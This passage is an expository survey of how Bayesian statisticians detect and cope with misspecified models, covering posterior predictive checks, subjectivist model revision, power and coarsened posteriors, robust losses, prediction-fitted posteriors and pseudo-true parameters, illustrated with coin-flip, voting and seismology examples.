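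Gelman and Shalizi point out that most statisticians don't believe their models, so their honest prior probability for the whole set of hypotheses is zero. They treat the prior as a device that keeps estimates from following the data too closely. On this view, the Dutch book hardly matters, because someone who doesn't regard the model's probabilities as their own odds wouldn't accept the bookmaker's first bet.

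Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, agree that a posterior can't be the whole of inference but want to keep Bayesian confirmation at the centre. Their humble Bayesian checks the model and considers whether its conclusions can support claims about the world. They also object that if the prior isn't a real probability distribution, the posterior has no clear meaning, which weakens the checks. Gelman and Shalizi (2013) reply in *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’* that this is a good Popperian point, because the more definitely people commit themselves to a model, the more they can learn from its failure.

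Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, argues that when an analyst sees a pattern in a graph that the model missed, this may already be a Bayesian inference. Some psychologists explain perception in this way. For example, people see a shaded disc as a bump if its top is lighter and as a dent if its bottom is lighter, because they expect light to come from above. An analyst may similarly have many patterns in mind, each with a prior probability, and see the one that the data make probable.

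For calculated checks, Kruschke recommends adding the suspected pattern to a larger model and estimating it. He simulated 50 points from a curve with some extreme outliers and fitted a straight line. A test statistic comparing the two end points with the two middle ones gave a tail probability of 0.116, so the check didn't reject the line. A larger model with a term for curvature estimated that term at 0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.20 to 0.26, clearly excluding zero. He then looked for oddities in the larger model's residuals and invented a statistic to match. It gave a tail probability of 0.032, so this check rejected the model that had produced the data.

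These examples make a convincing case against badly chosen statistics. The first statistic used only four of the 50 points, in data full of outliers, and the second was found by searching the same data that it tested. The examples are less convincing as an argument that checks are unnecessary, since Kruschke knew to add curvature only because he had seen it in a graph.

The alternating coin has the same difficulty. An analyst can add a parameter for the chance that a flip differs from the one before, with all values equally credible at first. After twenty alternating flips, the posterior gives a 95 per cent probability that this chance is above 0.86. This is ordinary Bayesian estimation, but something had to prompt the analyst to add the parameter. If Kruschke is right, the analyst had alternation in mind all along and wrote down only part of their prior, so they never abandoned it. But nobody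 can inspect the unwritten part, and almost any change of belief has some Bayesian description, so it is hard to see what observation would count against this claim. Kruschke says only that perceiving such a pattern could be Bayesian.

Scientists also can't have had every later discovery in mind when they set their priors. Gelman and Shalizi discuss the philosopher Wesley Salmon's proposal that scientists choose between paradigms by their posterior probabilities. A theory needs a positive prior to have a positive posterior, so astronomers would have had to give some probability to Einstein's theory of gravity before anyone had stated it.

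Gelman and Shalizi concede in their reply that Kruschke may be right about perception. If they tried to program a computer to do a whole Bayesian data analysis, they expected no problem with inference, and they could just about imagine the program building larger models from a set of basic parts. But they couldn't see how it would judge whether simulated data look like the real data without some inner observer. They also admit that, as the philosopher Deborah Mayo had noticed, their account doesn't specify when a discrepancy is large enough to matter or what to do about it.

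Mayo also doubts that rejecting a model is purely deductive, though she thinks it is as close to deduction as statistics can get. In a blog exchange with Gelman, she warns that a failed check doesn't justify whichever replacement fits the same data better. Gelman answers that he doesn't use checks to infer a new model. Ten alternating flips of the coin are a good reason to doubt that the flips are independent, but only further flips can show whether the alternation will last.

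### How a strict subjectivist might do it

The hardest case is someone who thinks all probability is personal. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti held this view, and wrote that probability does not exist. Such a person can't call a model false in the usual sense, because they don't think a coin has a true chance of heads that the model could get wrong. The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld asks in *How a (radical) Subjectivist can revise a statistical model* what could then lead them to change it.

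For de Finetti, a model is a judgement about which differences matter. A person who thinks the order of the flips is irrelevant, so that all sequences with the same number of heads are equally probable, considers the flips exchangeable. De Finetti proved that for an infinite sequence, this is equivalent to treating the flips as independent with an unknown bias. Subjectivists who agree on exchangeability can share a model even if their priors for the bias differ.

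One answer, which de Finetti and others developed, is to follow Cromwell's rule and leave some probability for everything possible. Suppose a drug either works or fails for each patient. The subjectivist allows men and women to have different success rates but puts most of the prior on the rates being equal, and lets Bayes' rule decide. No departure from the rule is necessary, so there is no Dutch book. Seidenfeld has two worries about this:

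- The subjectivist has to choose the factors in advance. They might include age, number of siblings or favourite music as well as sex, and the method covers only a finite list.
- The factors on the list may pass while something else is wrong. Suppose the patients are ten married couples, and the drug works for exactly one partner in each, five of them men and five women. The two sexes do equally well, yet the results are far from exchangeable. If five men and five women respond, the chance that every couple splits is only 1 in 252.

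Seidenfeld's alternative combines Fisher's significance tests with an idea of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. A group of subjectivists who all accept exchangeability see twenty flips that strictly alternate between one and zero, starting with a one. Given that there are ten ones, exchangeability makes all 184,756 arrangements equally probable, whatever anybody's prior for the bias, so they must all agree that this arrangement was very improbable. They may then ask, as Peirce did, what hypothesis would make it unsurprising. One answer is that the odd and even flips have different biases. Peirce called this step abduction. It justifies testing a hypothesis on new data, but not yet believing it.

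A subjectivist who changes models in this way has still departed from Bayes' rule, which makes Weinstein's limit relevant, along with the question of how often such alarms occur. Seidenfeld notes that any twenty results with ten ones can be divided into a group of ten ones and a group of ten zeros, but he leaves open how to restrict the divisions that count. There are 92,378 ways to divide twenty flips into two groups of ten. Under exchangeability, given ten ones, each has a probability of 1/92,378 of separating the ones from the zeros perfectly. These probabilities add up to one, so anyone who chooses the division after seeing the flips will always find a perfect one. If they must name a hundred simple divisions beforehand, such as odd and even places or first half and second half, the chance of a perfect separation is at most about 0.1 per cent, and with $100 at stake after the change a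 bookmaker can be sure of no more than 11 cents.

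## What can be done once the whole set is judged wrong?

Someone who concludes that every hypothesis in the set is false can look for a better set, or keep the old one and use it more cautiously. The choice depends on whether the set's error affects the question they want to answer. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails, and the set contains only hypotheses of independent flips. The posterior correctly puts the long-run share of heads near one half, so someone who needs only that number can keep the set, but betting on the next flip requires a new set that includes hypotheses in which each flip depends on the last.

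*Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth* (Vassend 2016) distinguishes false assumptions about how we measure something from false hypotheses about the thing itself. A person weighing an object may wrongly assume that the scale's errors follow a normal distribution. The object still has a mass, so "the mass is 2 kg" can be true, although the probability assigned to it may be inaccurate. But if a forecaster wrongly assumes that rainfall changes at a constant rate with air pressure, no estimate of that rate can be true.

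A set of hypotheses that fits the data better can also give a worse answer to the question being asked. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, simulated data from two groups with slightly skewed distributions. They modelled the data as a mixture of normal distributions and estimated how many there were. As the sample grew, the posterior favoured more and more of them, because several normal curves can approximate one skewed curve. The extra curves do no harm when estimating the overall distribution, but they are misleading when counting the groups.

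### Enlarging the set

In the voting study described earlier, Gelman and Shalizi began with this model:

P(voter chooses the Republican) = logit⁻¹(aₛ + b × x)

Here x is income, coded from −2 for the poorest of five categories to 2 for the richest, and logit⁻¹ is a function that turns any number into a probability. aₛ differs from state to state, but the slope b is the same in every state. For example, if aₛ is 0 and b is 0.2, the Republican share rises from 40 per cent in the poorest category to 60 per cent in the richest.

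When the first model failed, the researchers replaced it with one that gave each state its own slope, bₛ. The first model is the special case in which all the slopes are equal. The second model failed too, after the 2008 election, especially when they tried to estimate the votes of different ethnic groups. They kept the varying slopes as a baseline and added terms that let support rise and fall with income in other patterns. They spent months fitting, plotting and changing the model before they were satisfied with the fit.

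A new hypothesis need not contain the old ones. The British statistician Dennis Lindley called adding one "extending the conversation". Polson and Sokolov (2025) explain in *Bayesian Double Descent* that adding a hypothesis changes P(D), the overall probability of the data, but does not change the odds among the old hypotheses. Suppose the set holds only the biases 1/4 and 3/4, with even prior odds, and a coin lands heads 52 times in 100. Somebody then adds the fair coin with a prior of 1 per cent, taken equally from the other two.

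| Chance of heads | Posterior before | Posterior after |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.2% | 0.0003% |
| 3/4 | 98.8% | 0.025% |
| 1/2 | not in the set | 99.97% |

The odds in favour of 3/4 over 1/4 are 81 to one in both columns, while P(D) is about 3,900 times higher with the fair coin included. The old calculation therefore gave the right odds between those two hypotheses. Adding a hypothesis leaves the old odds unchanged only if its prior is taken from the old hypotheses in proportion to their own priors. Someone who thought of "alternating" as a variety of "fair" might take its prior from "fair" alone, which would change the odds between "fair" and the other old hypotheses.

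A hypothesis built to match a pattern will fit it even if the pattern arose by chance. Gelman and Shalizi's last model shows John McCain doing much better among New Yorkers in the second income category than in the first or third. They find this suspicious and trace it to the raw data, which the model had only partly smoothed. Their plots cover five income categories in each of 48 states. Even if a model is right, at least one of the 240 groups will deviate by three standard errors or more nearly half the time.

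Gelman and Shalizi could add a term for New York, but the survey that prompted it would then seem to confirm it. They say the natural next step is to look at other surveys, since they may have learned all they can from this one. If the same group is two standard errors too high in a second survey, chance would produce a result that high only about 2 per cent of the time, and they would not need to correct for the other 239 groups.

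### Making the data count for less

Sometimes nobody can think of a better set, or the better set is too complicated to use. One way to go on with the old set is to raise the likelihood to a power w, usually below one:

P_w(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × P(D | θ)^w

Updating with the likelihood raised to a power w gives what statisticians call a power posterior, and they call w the learning rate. If w is 1, this is Bayes' rule. For a coin, n flips count as w × n flips.

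If a coin lands heads 30 times in 50 flips, the clerk who writes down every result twice records 60 heads in 100. With a uniform prior, the ordinary posterior then gives a 95 per cent interval for the bias from 0.50 to 0.69, which just excludes a fair coin. With w = 1/2, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.72, the same as if the clerk had written each result once.

A power w below 1 reduces overconfidence but does little to correct a wrong forecast. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, the forecast for the next flip is 0.600 with w = 1 and 0.598 with w = 0.1. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove under general conditions that in large samples the choice of power has almost no effect on predictions, whether or not the model is right. The choice matters more in small samples. After three heads in three flips, the forecast is 0.80 with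 w = 1 and 0.57 with w = 0.1, and a very large w makes another head almost certain.

Choosing the power w is rarely as easy as in the clerk's case. Jewson lists several methods. One adjusts w until 95 per cent intervals would contain the closest parameter value in about 95 per cent of repeated samples, and another matches the spread from resampling the data. A single power generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter of a model at once.

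Zafar and Nicholls (2024), in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, suggest raising the likelihood to the lowest power at which a posterior predictive check does not reject the model at the 10 per cent level. They tried this on a model of how word meanings change over time. But *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this check can't distinguish between powers in the Gaussian linear model, one of the most common in statistics. The method therefore needs testing on each new kind of model.

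Raising the likelihood to a fixed power w also does not stop the posterior from concentrating on a false hypothesis. Suppose again that a coin is fair but the only hypotheses are that its chance of heads is 1/4 or 3/4. With w = 0.1, 100 more heads than tails gives odds of 59,000 to one for 3/4, instead of 5 × 10^47 to one. But a lead of 1,000 heads, which is ordinary after a million flips, brings the odds back to 5 × 10^47 to one.

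### Conditioning on data that are nearly right

Miller and Dunson avoid this by lowering the power as the data accumulate. They suppose that some ideal data follow the model exactly, and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted copy. Bayes' rule should then condition on the ideal data being close to the observed data, rather than equal to them. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the frequencies in the two data sets. Since nobody knows how large the corruption is, they give its limit an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. The result, which they call a coarsened posterior, is approximately a power posterior with

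w = 1 / (1 + n/α)

When n is much smaller than α, w is close to 1 and the coarsened posterior is nearly the ordinary one. When n is much larger than α, the data carry about as much weight as α observations.

The user chooses α by deciding how much corruption to tolerate. When testing whether a coin is fair, a tolerance of ε in the share of heads corresponds to α = 1/(2ε²), so a tolerance of 0.02 gives 1,250. The table uses Miller and Dunson's formulas to compare the posterior probabilities that the coin is fair, given even prior odds against the hypothesis that the bias could be anything.

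| Flips | Share of heads | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 51% | 95% | 94% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 92% | 96% |
| 100,000 | 51% | 0.00005% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 1.8% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 4 × 10^−28 % | 0.9% |

The coarsened posterior ignores a deviation of one point, which is within the tolerance, but still detects a deviation of six points. With hypothesized biases of 1/4 and 3/4 and α = 100, a lead of 100 heads in 10,000 flips gives odds of only three to one, and a lead of 1,000 heads in a million flips gives odds of 1.1 to one. The odds approach even, as Autzen thinks they should when two false hypotheses are equally far from the truth.

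Coarsening loses information when the data are cleaner than the user feared, as the fourth row of the table shows. Lai et al. (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, add that choosing the tolerance for a complicated model can require fitting it dozens of times. In their experiments coarsening worked well in many cases but failed in some simple ones, and it has no formal guarantee of finding the right model.

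### Losses that outliers cannot dominate

Neither method helps much with a few outliers. Suppose nine measurements lie between 9 and 11 and average 10, but somebody records the tenth as 100. If the model assumes normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the posterior is centred on 19 with a standard deviation of 0.3, far from every measurement. Lowering the power would widen the posterior, but its centre would stay at 19.

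The trouble comes from surprisal, which under a normal distribution grows with the square of the distance. Jewson reviews posteriors that replace it with another loss ℓ:

P_ℓ(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × exp( −ℓ(D, θ) )

Huber's loss grows with the square of the distance up to a cut-off, and in proportion to the distance beyond it. With the usual cut-off of 1.345 standard deviations, the posterior for the ten measurements is centred near 10.15, and would stay there even if the last entry were 1,000. An older remedy is to keep surprisal but assume errors with heavier tails, although Jewson cites cases where even the tails of the popular Student's t distribution were too thin to stop outliers from affecting the posterior.

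The choice of loss determines what the user learns about, since under a wrong model two sensible losses can lead to different parameter values even with unlimited data. The scale of a loss is also arbitrary. Doubling the loss does not change the best parameter value but narrows the posterior, so the user must also choose a learning rate. And if the "outliers" are real, as deaths in an epidemic might be, a loss that limits their influence hides what the user most needs to know.

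### Fitting the forecast

*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) proposes a posterior designed for prediction. Like the ordinary posterior, it balances surprisal against closeness to the prior. But it uses the surprisal of the hypotheses' averaged forecast, whereas the ordinary posterior uses the average of their individual surprisals.

| Posterior | Misfit to observation y |
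|---|---|
| Ordinary | average over θ of −log P(y given θ) |
| Prediction-fitted | −log of the average over θ of P(y given θ) |

The ordinary posterior and the prediction-fitted posterior use the same penalty for moving away from the prior. The ordinary posterior judges each hypothesis by how well it fits all the data by itself, so the best one eventually takes all the weight. The prediction-fitted posterior judges the hypotheses' combined prediction, so different hypotheses can account for different parts of the data. If half the measurements lie near 0 and half near 6, and the model assumes one centre and a standard deviation of 1, the ordinary posterior settles on 3, where there are no data. The prediction-fitted posterior puts about half its weight near 0 and half near 6.

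If the hypothesized biases are 1/4 and 3/4 and 10,000 flips give 5,050 heads, the ordinary posterior puts the probability of heads on the next flip at 0.75. The prediction-fitted posterior gives 3/4 a weight of 0.51, so its forecast is 0.505. McLatchie and colleagues prove that such forecasts converge to those of the best weighted average of the hypotheses. If the model is wrong, the weights generally stay spread out however much data arrive. The researchers think this matches how scientists react to a measurement that no version of their theory can explain, since more of the same data doesn't make them surer of any version. A drawback is that the method has no simple rule for updating after each new observation.

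Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, turn the comparison into a test, which they first published in 2025:

1. Fit both posteriors to the data and measure how much their forecasts differ.
2. Simulate many data sets from the fitted model, fit both posteriors to each, and measure the differences again.
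3. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, conclude that the model is misspecified.

The test needs no rival model or held-out data, and a user whose model fails can switch to the prediction-fitted forecasts at once. In three simple regression problems, the observed difference lay far out in the tail when the model was wrong. Faults were easier to detect with larger samples and harder to detect with more parameters. Changing the learning rate by a factor of ten made little difference to the p-values. Liu and colleagues' proof about the false alarm rate covers only models that are linear in their parameters, and it assumes a rate of convergence that nobody has yet established.

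They also tried a problem from seismology, where each fit takes so much computation that they compared the posteriors by eye. In a simulation, 16 sensors around a region recorded 256 travel times of seismic waves, and the model estimated the wave speed in 441 grid cells. With the correct sensor positions, the two posteriors looked almost identical. With wrong positions, they clearly differed, and the ordinary posterior was overconfident near the sensors. But in the centre of the region the ordinary posterior was less certain than the other, which the researchers found curious. This is one simulated example with a known fault, so it doesn't show how often a comparison by eye would raise a false alarm.

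The method can detect a fault only if a mixture of the hypotheses predicts better than the best single one. For a single coin flip, a mixture of biases gives the same forecast as its average bias. So if the set contains every bias and the coin alternates between heads and tails, both posteriors forecast one half and the test does not detect that the set is wrong.

### What a probability means for a false hypothesis

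All these methods give positive probabilities to hypotheses that the user believes to be false. If the probability of a hypothesis is the probability that it is true, these probabilities should be zero. Vassend calls this the interpretive problem. For example, linguists calculate probabilities for family trees of languages, though they know that languages don't split in an instant and never influence each other afterward, as the trees assume.

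Vassend thinks some proposed solutions do not work. Gelman and Shalizi treat the prior as a way to stabilize estimates, which Vassend considers an admission of defeat. Morey and colleagues say that models are neither true nor false and recommend odds between them, but it is unclear what odds of five to one between two such models would mean. Another proposal is to assign a probability to the statement "0.3 is the best value for the coin's bias". But this statement, unlike "the bias is 0.3", doesn't imply any probability for heads, so it has no likelihood to use in Bayes' rule.

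*New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2018) develops two other readings of a hypothesis's probability. On the first, it is the probability that the hypothesis is the closest to the truth of those in the set. On the second, which Sprenger proposed, it is the probability that the hypothesis would be true if one of those in the set were. The paper argues that the readings are equivalent, because the hypothesis closest to the truth is the one that holds in the possible world most similar to ours where some hypothesis in the set is true.

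On both readings, probabilities depend on the user's purpose. Suppose engineers use a straight line to approximate the curved relationship between air pressure and wind speed in storms. If they are designing a building, the closest line is the one with the smallest maximum error. If they know that wind speed changes only slowly with pressure, they can rule out some very steep lines. If a line counted as close when it matched the curve at even one point, steep lines would be more probable, because they are more likely to cross the curve.

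These readings make sense of the prior, but the ordinary posterior doesn't fit them well. Take Yang and Zhu's hypotheses that a coin's bias is 0.42 or 0.6, with even prior odds. If the coin lands heads 520 times in 1,000, the posterior for 0.6 is 0.999. But somebody who thinks the true bias could be anything between 0 and 1 should give a probability of only 0.73 that it is closer to 0.6 than to 0.42 in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The figure of 0.999 is right only for somebody who assumes that one of the two biases produced the flips. The usual likelihood therefore makes us too confident about which hypothesis is closest.

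### Acting on the closest value

Even if we knew which parameter value was closest to the truth, it might not be the right one to act on. Economists often want a quantity that exists whether or not their model is right, such as the average effect of a job-training programme on wages. Suppose five methods of estimating the effect should agree if the model is right, but they give 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 even with unlimited data. If the methods have equal weight, the closest value is 3, because it gives the smallest sum of squared gaps, 10.

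Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a Bayesian should act as though the effect were 3. They study priors under which the methods' errors average zero and only the overall size of the errors matters, not their pattern. The posterior concentrates on 3 only if the prior makes large errors extremely improbable and assumes the model is almost exactly right. Even after seeing that the five methods disagree, the Bayesian must still believe that the errors are as small as they can be.

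This belief is fragile, because it changes if the Bayesian gives even a tiny probability to a broader distribution that allows large errors. The disagreement between the methods is practically impossible under the original distribution, so the broader one ends up with nearly all the probability, as Jaynes's reserve hypothesis did after fifty bad widgets. The posterior then stays spread out. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the closest value matters for decisions only in special cases.

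They also provide an interval that is centred on the closest value and widens as the misfit grows. They treat the disagreement between methods like random error in a regression. For the five estimates above, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.0 to 5.0. If the estimates had been 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, it would run from 2.8 to 3.2. Before the data are seen, the interval has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true effect under every prior of the kind they study.

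A more familiar approach is to set a limit on the total squared error and keep every value of the effect whose error is within it. The resulting range narrows as the model fits worse. With a limit of 12, the five widely spread estimates leave a range of 3 ± 0.6, while the five close ones leave 3 ± 1.5. The interval of Andrews and colleagues avoids this problem, but it relies on the methods' errors averaging zero. If all five methods overstate the effect by 2, they will agree perfectly, and the interval will shrink to a single wrong number.
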